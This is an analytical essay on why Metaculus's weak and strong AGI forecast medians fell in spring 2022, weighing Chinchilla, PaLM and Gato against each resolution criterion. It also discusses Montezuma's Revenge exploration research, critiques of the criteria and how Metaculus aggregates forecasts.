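Models had already passed the 90% threshold for common sense before either paper came out. WinoGrande's creators collected about 44,000 problems from online workers. To make the test more robust, they then removed problems that simple classifiers could solve from statistical patterns in the wording, as *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes. About 12,000 were left. The best model at the time scored 79.1% and people scored 94%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

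Models soon passed it. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) reported a record of 86.6%. That figure is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the amount of training data, so it also reflects performance with very little data and doesn't mean the model narrowly missed the required accuracy. UNICORN's accuracy on the public leaderboard was 91.2%, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). In February 2022, *ST-MoE* reported 96.1% for a Google model on the 1,267 problems of the development set, which researchers use to check their work before the final test.

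These models had been further trained (fine-tuned) on WinoGrande's own practice problems. Models given only a prompt scored much lower. GPT-3 had scored 77.7% in 2020 with a few examples in its prompt. With no examples, the best score before the spring was about 73%, and Chinchilla raised it to 74.9%. PaLM probably scored higher, since Winograd-style problems were among the 29 tasks on which it did so well, but it is very unlikely to have reached 90%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% a year later with a few examples.

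Whether PaLM and Chinchilla helped with the Winograd criterion depends on whether fine-tuned scores count. The criteria don't forbid fine-tuning on Winograd problems, and if those scores count, the two models had nothing left to add. But the criteria also require a single system to pass every test. *ST-MoE* notes that a disadvantage of fine-tuning is that it requires a different model for each task, and a model fine-tuned on Winograd problems might be useless for conversation or mathematics. However, its developers trained a smaller version on a mixture of many tasks at once, so fine-tuning doesn't have to produce a specialist. Whether or not fine-tuned scores count, WinoGrande should not have kept a forecaster's date in the 2040s.

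### Programming

Of the strong question's four text tests, the programming criterion was the furthest from its threshold. It requires a system to solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS at the first attempt. A correct program can still fail if it runs too slowly, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. That paper introduced Codex, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) gives Codex's first-attempt accuracy as 4.14% on the introductory problems, which are easier than the interview ones. Codex solved 25% of the introductory problems when given a thousand attempts at each. On the interview problems, a small version of DeepMind's AlphaCode from early 2022 scored 5.6%, possibly with more than one attempt, according to the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025).

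Google tested PaLM on other programming tasks, where it did about as well as Codex after training on one fiftieth as much code in Python, the language APPS uses. This similarity to Codex suggests that PaLM would have solved only a few percent of the APPS problems at the first attempt. DeepMind did not test Chinchilla on writing programs.

The table sets out all eight criteria as they stood in spring 2022.

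| Criterion | Threshold | Best result before March 2022 | What Chinchilla and PaLM added | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: Turing test | Reliable pass, Loebner Silver type | No pass | No judged test | The whole criterion |
| Weak: Winograd schemas | 90% | 96.1% fine-tuned, 77.7% with a few examples in the prompt, about 73% with none | Chinchilla 74.9% with no examples, PaLM probably higher | 90% in a system that also meets the other criteria |
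| Weak: SAT mathematics | 75th percentile, from page images | 55% on GSM8K, 6.9% on MATH | PaLM 58% on GSM8K, 8.8% on MATH | Harder problems, images, the limit on SAT papers |
| Weak: Montezuma's Revenge | All 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Not a text test | Nothing | The whole criterion |
| Strong: Turing test | Two hours, with images and audio | No pass | No judged test | The whole criterion |
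| Strong: model car | Assembly without help | Not a text test | Nothing | The whole criterion |
| Strong: MMLU | Mean of 90%, every subject at least 75% | Gopher: mean 60.0%, 12 subjects at 75% | Chinchilla: mean 67.6%, 29 subjects at 75% | 22.4 points on the mean, 28 subjects |
| Strong: APPS | 90% of interview problems, first attempt | About 4% on easier problems | PaLM about level with Codex on other code tests | Nearly all of it |

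### How much of the fall could this explain?

In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, Alexander doubted that PaLM, Chinchilla and DALL-E 2 explained much of the shift in forecasts. They did not seem to him more important than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E. He could think of four or five equally exciting results in the past decade, and it seemed strange to him that this group should halve the remaining time to AGI. He added that he was no expert.

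Treating the combined forecast as one person's opinion gives rough bounds on what forecasters believed. Let $q$ be the probability that some system would meet the conversation, common-sense and mathematics criteria by October 2042, and let $r$ be the probability that a system meeting those three would also meet the rest (the game, and everything in one system). The product $qr$ was 0.50 in March and about 0.71 by 20 April. If the two papers changed only $q$, which cannot exceed 1, then $r$ was at least about 0.71 throughout, and $q$ was at most about 0.70 in March.

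Forecasters must have started with at least a 30% chance that the three language and mathematics tests would still be unpassed in 2042. If $r$ was close to its minimum, they must have lost nearly all of that doubt within three weeks. A higher $r$ would mean they started with even more doubt. WinoGrande can't have caused the doubt, since models had already passed 90% on it, but SAT mathematics could account for some of it.

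The forecast then depends mostly on the Turing test, for which neither paper reported a result, though there was indirect evidence. PaLM could explain jokes that its developers had not found anywhere on the web, and a better predictor of text is likely to be a better conversationalist. But the developers chose those examples, and explaining a joke to a cooperative researcher is much easier than fooling a judge who is looking for mistakes. A forecaster could reasonably have moved the expected date for passing the Turing test some years earlier on this evidence, but it was weak support for moving from serious doubt to near certainty.

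The same argument is harder to apply to the strong question, which also requires assembling a model car, because nothing in either paper involved a robot. The question's median still fell about twelve years between March and 20 April. Forecasters who thought the car was the hardest criterion and had based their date on it had no reason to change that date because of these results.

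## How Gato bore on the single-system and video-game criteria

Five weeks after PaLM, DeepMind published Gato, a single network that controlled a robot, played Atari games, captioned photographs and held simple conversations. This mattered for the weak question because Chinchilla and PaLM had no bearing on Montezuma's Revenge, or on whether anyone would build a single system that could both play it and take the exams. Gato was good evidence that one system could combine language with games, but much weaker evidence about Montezuma's Revenge itself.

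### One stream of tokens

Gato works like a language model, predicting the next token in a sequence, but its tokens can represent more than text. DeepMind's researchers split text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 and cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They represented button presses as whole numbers below 1,024. They sorted continuous readings, such as joint angles and motor forces, into 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000 upwards, just after the text tokens. One moment of an Atari game therefore consists of the squares of the screen, a separator and the button the player pressed.

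The network learned to predict the text and the actions but not the images. For a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$, training adjusted the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{L} m(l)\,\log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}),$$

where $m(l)$ is 1 if token $l$ is text or an action and 0 otherwise. A word in a sentence and a push of the joystick count in the same way.

To make Gato play a game, the researchers first gave it part of a recording of successful play to show it the task. Then they gave it the current screen, Gato produced a button press, and the game moved on to the next screen. The numbers that represent button presses also represent some pieces of text, so their meaning depends on the context.

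*A Generalist Agent* gives Gato's size as 1.18 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of Chinchilla's. The team kept it small so that it could control a robot arm in real time. Training took four days on 256 chips and covered about 520 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly $3.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, less than 1% of what Chinchilla needed. The compute required was therefore not what had kept people from combining language and games before.

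### What Gato could do

Gato's 604 tasks consisted of 596 control tasks (games, simulated bodies and robot arms) and eight collections of text or captioned images. Plain text made up 6.7% of the training mixture. On more than 450 tasks, Gato scored at least halfway between random play and the specialist program that supplied its training examples.

Atari was one of Gato's weaker areas. Across the 51 main Atari games, it averaged 30.9% of the specialists' performance, compared with 91.4% in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation tasks. Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 23 games on which Gato matched or beat the average human. *A Generalist Agent* does not name all 51 games or give a score for each, so it is unclear whether Gato trained on Montezuma's Revenge and played worse than an average person, or never trained on it.

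DeepMind also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44 of the 51 games. So at this size, learning everything else as well considerably reduced Atari performance. The researchers expected larger models to do better, and performance rose steadily across the three sizes they tried. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (October 2022) calls Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for agents that act in an environment, but says it did not yet fully benefit from the shared training.

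The robot had 20 seconds to stack a red block on a blue one. With shapes missing from its training data, Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts on one set of blocks and 66.5% on another, almost the same as a program trained only for stacking. Assembling the strong question's model car is much harder. A robot that got each of 100 assembly steps right 99% of the time would finish only 37% of its cars, unless it could recover from mistakes. Still, Gato was the first of the three spring models to have any bearing on that criterion, and the strong question's median fell by about nine years between April and July.

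In conversation, Gato's replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong, even in examples the researchers had hand-picked. Gato made no progress toward passing the Turing test, and the researchers reported no results on Winograd schemas or SAT problems.

### The doubt that Gato removed

In his comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, David Johnston doubted that researchers would be interested in meeting the criteria. He explained that the criteria might therefore stay unmet well after a focused effort could have met them, until AI became so capable that some system met them more or less by accident.

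This is a forecast with a delay in it. If $T_f$ is the date when a focused effort could succeed and $W$ is the wait until somebody makes one, the question resolves at

$$T = T_f + W.$$

Gato did "exactly these tasks", in Johnston's words, so he no longer saw much reason to expect a long wait, and he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. If removing that wait explains the whole eight-year change, he must have thought all along that a determined laboratory could meet the criteria by about 2026.

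Gato probably doesn't account for all of Johnston's eight-year shift. His 2034 forecast dates from before the April fall, when the community forecast was 2042, and he said he tends to defer somewhat to the community. The community forecast had already moved about ten years earlier by the time Gato appeared, so some of his shift may have come from following it. But he credited Gato, and his explanation fits what Gato was. He learned that a leading laboratory wanted to put together components he hadn't doubted. This is consistent with the point, made by people who thought Gato should have surprised nobody, that the components were already public.

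He was right that the interest would last. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a language model that its developers adapted into a single agent for robot manipulation, navigation, video games and computer interfaces. It matched or beat specialised systems on many tests, whereas Gato mostly had not.

Gato met the single-system clause in a literal sense, since one set of parameters performed all its tasks. The clause's examples require somewhat more, such as reporting progress while playing a game. Gato's Atari recordings contained screens and button presses but no commentary, and nobody showed it talking about a game in progress.

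### Why the slowest criterion matters most

Since the slowest criterion sets the date, evidence about it moves the median most. Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster gives the conversation, common-sense and mathematics criteria an 80% chance of being within reach in ten years, and gives a system that combines them with the game a 40% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

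$$0.80 \times 0.40 = 0.32,$$

and the median lies more than ten years away. Then Gato appears and the forecaster raises 40% to 85%. The chance of both becomes

$$0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.68,$$

and the median falls inside the decade.

Good news about language would have done much less. If the forecaster had become certain that AI would meet the language and mathematics criteria, the joint chance would have risen only to 40%. In general, if the joint probability is $P$ and one criterion's probability rises from $p$ by $\Delta p$, then

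$$\Delta P = P\,\frac{\Delta p}{p}.$$

Raising the probability of one criterion from 40% to 50% increases the chance of meeting all the criteria by a quarter, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases that chance by an eighth.

Suppose each part in the example has a constant chance of success per year. The median is then about 15.4 years away at first, and about seven years away after the news about combined systems. If someone had instead met all the language and mathematics criteria overnight, the median would still have been 13.6 years away.

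Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the criteria are independent. The real criteria are not, but the median moves into the decade however they are related. Two events with probabilities $a$ and $b$ have a joint probability between $a + b - 1$ and the smaller of $a$ and $b$. That range is 20% to 40% before the news and 65% to 80% afterwards, so the joint probability rises from below 50% to above it.

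The community's forecast moved less than in this example. Its probability of resolution by January 2029 rose from about 37% on 20 April to 50% on 19 June. If Gato caused the whole rise, and changed only what forecasters thought about the game and single-system criteria, their probability for those criteria rose by a factor of about 1.35, for example from 60% to 81%. That is a reasonable response to the first large system of its kind, and a smaller update than PaLM and Chinchilla would need to have caused to explain the April fall.

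### One hundred hours of Montezuma's Revenge

The game itself is where this account is weakest. The 100-hour limit allows 21.6 million frames, and the best-known programs had used far more.

To leave the first room, a player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. A program that presses buttons at random will almost never do all that in the right order. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DQN, a standard learning program of the time, still scored zero after 200 million frames.

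Researchers made progress by rewarding programs for finding anything new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes a program that earned a bonus for reaching screens unlike those it had often seen. After 50 million frames, it had visited 15 of the 24 rooms, while the same program without the bonus had visited two. Fifty million frames is about 231 hours, only a little over twice the limit, but this early method was still nine rooms short.

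Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a simpler way to measure novelty using two networks. One had fixed random parameters and turned each screen into a list of numbers. The other learned to predict those numbers from the screens the program had visited. Its errors were larger on new screens, so the size of the error could serve as the bonus. Their best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. Most of their runs used 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play, and some used 16 billion.

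Later researchers mostly pursued higher scores. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2019) describes a program that records the places it has reached, goes back to a promising one and explores from there. It scored over 43,000 points with no built-in knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best, and averaged over 650,000 with some. But a high score doesn't measure how long the program practised. Go-Explore could also return to a place by restoring a saved state of the game, and it isn't obvious how to count that as "real-time play".

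*Agent57* (2020) introduced a DeepMind program that beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set, but it needed about 90 billion frames per game, or 47 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), published four months after Gato, introduced MEME, a successor that needed far fewer frames. After 1 billion frames of the Atari game Alien, Agent57 averaged about 3,100 points and MEME about 84,000. Even MEME's shorter runs of 200 million frames, however, were about nine times the limit.

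| Method | Frames | Hours of play | Multiple of the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question's limit | 21.6 million | 100 | 1 | All 24 rooms required |
| Novelty bonus, 2016 | 50 million | 231 | 2.3 | 15 rooms |
| DQN | 200 million | 926 | 9.3 | Score of zero |
| Random Network Distillation, most runs | 1.97 billion | 9,120 | 91 | Best agent often found 22 rooms |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 417,000 | 4,167 | Above the human benchmark on 57 games |

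Forecasters had been too optimistic about this game before. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked for the best score that a program without built-in knowledge of the game would have reached by February 2023. The 35 participants gave a median of 1.08 million and a lower quartile of 137,000. The answer was 43,791, which looks like the 2019 Go-Explore result, apparently unbeaten in four years. The reason may be less the game's difficulty than researchers' lack of interest, which is what Johnston had worried about.

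### Would borrowed play count?

Gato learned Atari games by imitating recordings of a separate program, Muesli, rather than by playing them itself. Muesli practised each game for 200 million steps, and Gato learned from its better attempts. Someone judging a future Gato under the weak question would have to decide whether to count Muesli's hours of play.

Muesli's practice alone was at least nine times the limit, but Gato was trained on very little of it. The recordings come to about 25 million tokens per game. If each screen is divided into 20 squares, as in an example image in *A Generalist Agent*, each step takes about 22 tokens, so Gato was trained on around 1.1 million steps per game. At four frames per step, a common setting in Atari research, that is roughly 21 hours of play. By this rough estimate, Gato was well within the limit for each game, unless Muesli's practice also counts,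 which would put it far over.

The stricter reading seems right, although the criterion doesn't mention recordings and people do learn games by watching others. The system must learn from "just visual inputs and standard controls", and Gato's recordings also included the buttons Muesli had pressed. Burda and colleagues likewise treat expert demonstrations as a form of help, and compare their own method with others that didn't use them. More importantly, the looser reading would make the time limit nearly pointless, because a laboratory could let a specialist practise for 47 years and then show the general system a few of its best games.

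Imitation also depends on how well the copied program plays. The Atari-only network scored below the average human on seven games, as did the programs it had copied on those games. A copy of Muesli would be unlikely to find all 24 rooms unless Muesli had found them. Go-Explore could have supplied better recordings, which it produces automatically and with few resources. For a forecaster who expected the administrators to accept recordings, the rest of the game criterion was therefore close to routine engineering in May 2022.

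Without recordings, a general system would presumably have to learn the game quickly by drawing on what it already knew. In a small test of this, DeepMind kept one Atari game, Boxing, out of the training data, then taught it to a smaller version of Gato from a limited number of demonstrations. A network trained from scratch seemed to learn Boxing better, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of Gato's training data. On a new robot stacking task, however, Gato succeeded 60% of the time after 500 demonstrations, while a network trained from scratch succeeded 0.5% of the time. Gato's general training therefore helped it learn a new robot task but not a new video game, which is the kind of task the weak question includes.

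Gato's short memory was another problem. The model could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, or about 46 steps of play at 22 tokens each, and rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be hundreds of steps apart. The researchers added a mechanism that kept some information from earlier steps, but they had not trained Gato with it.

### The criterion that was left

Gato showed that a single network could talk, see and play, and that a major laboratory was interested enough to build one. It did not bring the 100-hour limit on learning the game closer to being met, and that requirement proved to be the slow one. Anthony's question was still open in October 2025, when the community's estimate was 17 October 2027. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted every criterion except the Atari game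 as met. His count is generous, because it credits the three tests to three different OpenAI models, one of which, GPT-3, fell well short of the WinoGrande threshold. But *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about OpenAI's computer-using agent, also attributes the question's long duration to the requirement that a unified system learn the game in under 100 hours.

By early 2026, Johnston's original worry about a long wait looked like the better forecast, because the requirement involving an old Atari game had still not been met even though language models were far better than any from 2022.

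## The view that the medians tracked a few tests and not general intelligence

While the weak question's median was falling, critics objected to its criteria, which included playing an old Atari game. In April 2022, Chris Leong took the six-year drop as a reason to prepare for short timelines. Ryan Carey replied that a system could solve all four of the question's tasks, which he thought were almost solved already, without being able to automate all human work. If he was right, the spring shift showed only that forecasters expected four tests to be passed sooner, and people who cited it as evidence about general intelligence had misread the question.

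The criteria give this objection considerable support. The longest tasks on either question are a two-hour conversation and the assembly of a model car, so a system could pass every test and still be useless on a month-long project. In a March 2023 comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, David Mathers described the tests as technical benchmarks of little importance in themselves, which people presume will accompany the ability to automate labour or scientific research. Another commenter asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald answered that forecasters were predicting only when the question's specific criteria would be met, not when weak AGI would arrive.

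Leong had anticipated this objection in a footnote to his post. He granted that the criteria were not quite what people usually mean by AGI, but he thought that a forecasting contest needs objective criteria and that an AI that met these would have immense implications anyway.

His point about objectivity was reasonable, since a score of 90% on WinoGrande is hard to misunderstand. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* left the outcome partly to agreement among industry experts, and one trader refused to bet on the grounds that such experts are biased. Metaculus has had similar trouble with a question about AI systems that can design other AI systems. To qualify, a system must be able to build a programming system that can write speech-transcription software "from scratch". Some people think that ordinary coding models can already do this with public data and a standard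 training script. Others think "from scratch" means that the AI has to invent a new design, so the two groups are forecasting different events.

Some critics would rather forecast the automation of AI research directly, since it worries them most. That question would be more relevant, but it would resolve only after the event people wanted to prepare for, and Metaculus could not score its forecasters until then.

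### How much the test date reveals about AGI

Leong's other claim, that a system meeting the criteria would matter greatly, depends on how likely such a system is to be general. Write $C$ for the event that some system meets the criteria by a given year, and $G$ for the event that a general AI, on whatever definition the reader prefers, exists by then. The probability of $G$ is

$$P(G) = P(G \mid C)\,P(C) + P(G \mid \text{not } C)\,\bigl(1 - P(C)\bigr).$$

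Suppose a reader in March 2022 thought general AI had a 60% chance of existing by 2042 if some system had met the criteria by then, and a 10% chance if none had. (Both numbers are invented.) Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the criteria would be met by 2042, which implies a 35% chance of general AI. By 20 April, the Metaculus forecast had risen to about 71%. If nothing else changed, the chance of general AI rose to about 45%, an increase only half as large as the forecast's 21-point rise.

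Even that half could disappear if forecasters had merely learned that the tests were easier than they had thought, because passing them would then be weaker evidence of generality. A drop in $P(G \mid C)$ from 60% to 45% would cancel the whole effect and leave the chance of general AI at 35%. Carey's objection is strongest if that spring's news showed only that the tests were easier than expected.

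This objection mostly doesn't apply to the April papers. Nobody had built Chinchilla or PaLM to pass the Metaculus tests, and both models improved on a very wide range of language tasks at once. That is evidence of broader ability, so there was little reason to lower $P(G \mid C)$. Gato is more open to the objection, because DeepMind gave it recorded examples of each of its tasks, and its general training did not seem to help it learn a new Atari game. To the extent that Gato caused it, the median's three-year drop after 21 April may therefore be weaker evidence about general intelligence than the earlier drop of about ten years.

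### Passing the tests without being general

Gato's method suggests an easy way to meet most of the weak question's criteria. A laboratory could take an existing language model and train it further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same parameters would handle all three, so the model would have no separate game-playing part, and it could discuss its answers as the single-system clause requires. The clause allows training on each test and doesn't require the model's explanations to be accurate, so a model trained this way could satisfy it and still be very bad at everything else.

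People who defend the criteria answer that the tests are varied enough to require some general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), an earlier issue of Scott Alexander's newsletter, called the question an easier problem than full human-level intelligence, but held that a system would need some impressive general intelligence to succeed in such different domains. The median at the time was 2036. One forecaster had argued in 2020 that the Atari game was important for this reason, and that without it the question would be far from AGI.

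Whether passing a variety of tests guarantees general intelligence depends on how the system acquired its skills. A person who can do algebra, understand ambiguous sentences and learn a video game can usually do many other things, because people learn them with the same general abilities. A network trained on thousands of examples of each task may have learned them more or less separately. Training on one task can also make a network worse at others, as happened with Gato's Atari scores.

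The Turing test is the best protection against this shortcut, but only if well-informed judges have enough time to expose a model trained mainly for small talk. The weak question doesn't guarantee them that time, so whether the test can distinguish a general system from one trained narrowly for the test depends largely on how the administrators interpret "reliably".

Nobody seems to have tried the shortcut, although it looked feasible by 2025. The only reward for doing so would be resolving a Metaculus question.

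The strong question is harder to pass in this way because it covers 57 academic subjects and requires a robot, but some people doubt that it is hard enough. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* bet on whether it would be absurd to call the system that settles the strong question AGI. As a rough guide, the market's creator will consider whether the system could run a company, develop new medicines or fight a war if it had more computing power and resources, or whether some basic limitation would stop it. In April 2026, the market gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but only a handful of people had traded, so this is little more than a few individuals' opinion.

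### Being general without passing the tests

By 2026, the opposite mismatch had become more pressing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Brockman has an interest in the answer, and plenty of people use a stricter definition than he does. But his statement could not settle either Metaculus question even if everyone agreed with him. Metaculus would accept a credible statement from a developer that its system can meet the written criteria, but Brockman was talking about AGI in general.

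*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the weak question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared. This is too generous, because GPT-3 could not play Atari games, Agent57 could not hold a conversation, and the question's single-system clause exists to rule out such pairs. But it shows how much a reader's idea of weak AGI can differ from the question's written criteria.

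The weak question may still be open because AI systems lack the ability, because nobody has run the tests, or because the wording prevents it from resolving. The reason differs among the four criteria.

| Weak criterion | Evidence of ability | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Ethan Mollick credits GPT-4.5 with an equivalent pass | Vague wording, and chatbots that nobody designed to pass as human |
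| Winograd schemas | Fine-tuned models above 90% since 2021, GPT-4 at 87.5% with a few examples | A score from the same system that passes the rest |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 did well | A documented test from page images |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Operator played a simplified first level with some help | All 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play |

#### Conversation

In a February 2026 tally reported by Blockchain.News, Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing a test equivalent to the weak form of the Loebner Prize. The criterion allows equivalent tests held outside the Loebner contest, but whether this result counts depends on who the judges were and how hard they tried. Under the administrators' clarification, a pass against casual judges would not be enough.

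The way companies train their chatbots also makes it harder for them to pass a Turing test. A judge could expose a mainstream 2024 chatbot, however clever, by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because it would answer with a stiff lecture about its principles. A more intelligent chatbot would have the same problem unless somebody built a version that answered such questions as an ordinary person would, and a company that sells a helpful assistant has little reason to do that. In principle, AI could therefore become fully general while every released system still failed the Turing test.

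#### Common sense and mathematics

The Winograd and SAT criteria test abilities that AI systems clearly have. GPT-4 nearly reached the WinoGrande threshold in 2023, and a newer general model would very probably pass.

For several years, the wording of the mathematics criterion was a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the problems. Most language models had probably seen more SAT exams in training than the criterion allowed, and companies rarely disclose exactly what text they train on. So a model could answer every question correctly and still not qualify, or its developers might be unable to prove that it did. When critics raised this in late 2023, someone suggested testing the models on an exam written after their training data ended. That would be a sensible way to rule out memorised answers, but it wouldn't satisfy the criterion's limit on SAT exams in the training data. One critic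 said he would be very upset if Metaculus changed the rule and he lost a forecast because of it. The limit later disappeared, which removed the main objection to counting an ordinary language model's SAT score.

#### The game

In a January draft essay, koratkar (2025) reported that Operator, OpenAI's first computer-using agent, could play a simplified version of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge with minimal assistance. Ability was still a serious obstacle at that point. Operator was nearly flawless at finding text on a screen but struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, which matter a lot in a game of ladders, ropes and moving skulls.

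Learning a new game from little experience, the skill that the 100-hour limit was meant to test, may no longer be a weakness of AI systems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments. The organisers recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra, at its highest setting and with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels.

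The ARC environments are turn-based, though, so a player can take any amount of time before each move, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge a badly timed jump kills the character. A tester could pause the Atari game while the model computes each move, and the criterion seems to allow this because it counts the equivalent of real-time play, not elapsed time. But at 60 frames per second and one decision every four frames, an hour of play takes 54,000 decisions, which would take 75 hours if a large model spent five seconds on each. A laboratory could easily run such a test, but a hobbyist might not want to.

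The model could save time by writing a small program to control the character, but the program would then be playing the game, which again raises the question of whether the single-system clause is met. The system is also supposed to learn from the screen and controls alone, and a language model trained on the web has probably read descriptions of all 24 rooms. A strict administrator could object to that, and a developer considering a demonstration would have to accept that risk.

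The most likely explanation for the delay in 2026 is that nobody with access to a leading model has cared enough to run all four tests on it and argue over the details. Models may still be unable to pass the game test, since no run within the limit has been accepted, but inability is much harder to believe for the exam and the schemas. The strong question is different because even a system that could do all the world's office work would fail it without capable robot hands.

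### The medians since 2024

The weak question's recent medians fit this explanation fairly well. Over eighteen months in which AI models improved enormously, the median date moved almost eighteen months later.

| Date of reading | Weak median | Time until the weak median | Strong median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 months | | Anthony |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | | Anthony |
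| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 | Anthony |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 to 13 months | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

Forecasters who gave the question a constant chance of resolving, about 29% per year, however good the models became, would produce a median that stayed two years away. The real distribution was wider than this rule implies, with quartiles of November 2026 and March 2032 in June 2026. A constant chance makes sense if resolution depends on when somebody decides to run the tests. It makes less sense as a forecast of general intelligence, unless forecasters had also become more pessimistic about AI in general. They may have, since the strong median also moved later by about three years between February and October 2025.

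Then both medians fell, the weak one by nearly ten months and the strong one by more than two years. The date of this fall is uncertain because copies of the Metaculus listing from 26 July and 26 October 2026 have identical figures, to the day. Forecasts from 1,800 people are unlikely to stay exactly the same for three months, so one of the two dates is probably wrong.

October looks more likely. The weak question had gained 65 comments since 20 June, compared with 52 in the nearly eight months before that. On 4 September, a commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, wrote that Metaculus's AGI median was February 2033 that day. If so, the strong median had not yet fallen when OpenAI released Astra. But the commenter may have been looking at an old figure, so July remains possible.

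If the reading does date from October, forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates that had already passed, because the weak question's lower quartile was 23 September 2026. The question can resolve to a past date, so a forecaster might reasonably think that a system such as Astra already qualifies and that nobody has yet proved it. Some of that probability may also come from people who had not updated their forecasts.

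### Did forecasters read the criteria?

Carey's objection assumes that the forecasters were at least forecasting the four tests. But in 2020, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the criteria in full and wondered how many forecasters had read them closely. A reply suggested that most Metaculus users are used to noticing where a question's wording differs from its intent.

Some forecasters clearly read the resolution criteria. One Manifold trader bet against weak AGI arriving by the end of 2025, citing the Atari game and the single-system clause. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, a date that passed without a qualifying system.

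The SAT limit provides a better test, because a careful reader would have had to take it seriously. Late in 2023, forecasters gave roughly a 20% chance that the weak question's criteria would be met during 2024, although the limit probably excluded every leading language model. As one critic pointed out, if they expected a different kind of program to succeed, new language models should not have moved their dates very much, but they did. It is more likely that many forecasters had overlooked the limit or expected Metaculus to waive it. The limit was later removed, so forecasts that ignored it were closer to the eventual rules.

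The same difficulty applies to April 2022, since the limit was likely to disqualify models such as Chinchilla and PaLM. Forecasters could still have treated the papers as evidence about what a more carefully trained model would do, so some fall in the median was consistent with the question's text. But if many of them were forecasting their own larger and vaguer idea of AGI, the median combined those dates with dates for the tests, and the critics' claim that it tracked a few tests is only partly true.

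## The view that new forecasters and a change of mood moved the medians

The community prediction can fall without anyone changing their mind if people who expect earlier dates join. Many people joined the weak question in April 2022. In a reply to Leong on 12 April, Basil Halperin wrote that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. According to another reply, about 60 had joined in the last few days. Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had moved to earlier dates or new forecasters with earlier dates had joined. He thought that if newcomers were responsible, the fall might be "just" a composition bias, meaning that the group's membership had changed but its members' opinions had not.

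Mood could have had a similar effect. If April's news frightened people more than it informed them, both new and existing forecasters may have chosen earlier dates than the papers justified.

### When the newcomers arrived

Most of the newcomers arrived after the fall had begun. Around 9 April, when the question had 298 forecasters, a LessWrong user pointed out that the median had moved from 2043 to 2039 in the past week. By then, only about 14 people had joined since mid-March. The other 56 or so joined over the next few days, while the median fell from 2039 to 2036. Newcomers could still have caused the drop from 2043 to 2039, because a handful of forecasts can move the median of a crowd of 300 on Metaculus.

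### How much the newest forecasts count

Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and ranks these from oldest (1) to newest ($n$), so a forecast from someone who joined in 2020 and updated yesterday ranks among the newest. The forecast with rank $i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{i}}$.

On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median of people's probabilities. On a date question, Metaculus combines whole distributions. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that forecaster $i$ gives to a date before $t$, the combined probability is

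$$F(t) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\sqrt{i}}\,F_i(t)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\sqrt{i}}},$$

and the median date is the date at which $F(t)$ reaches 50%.

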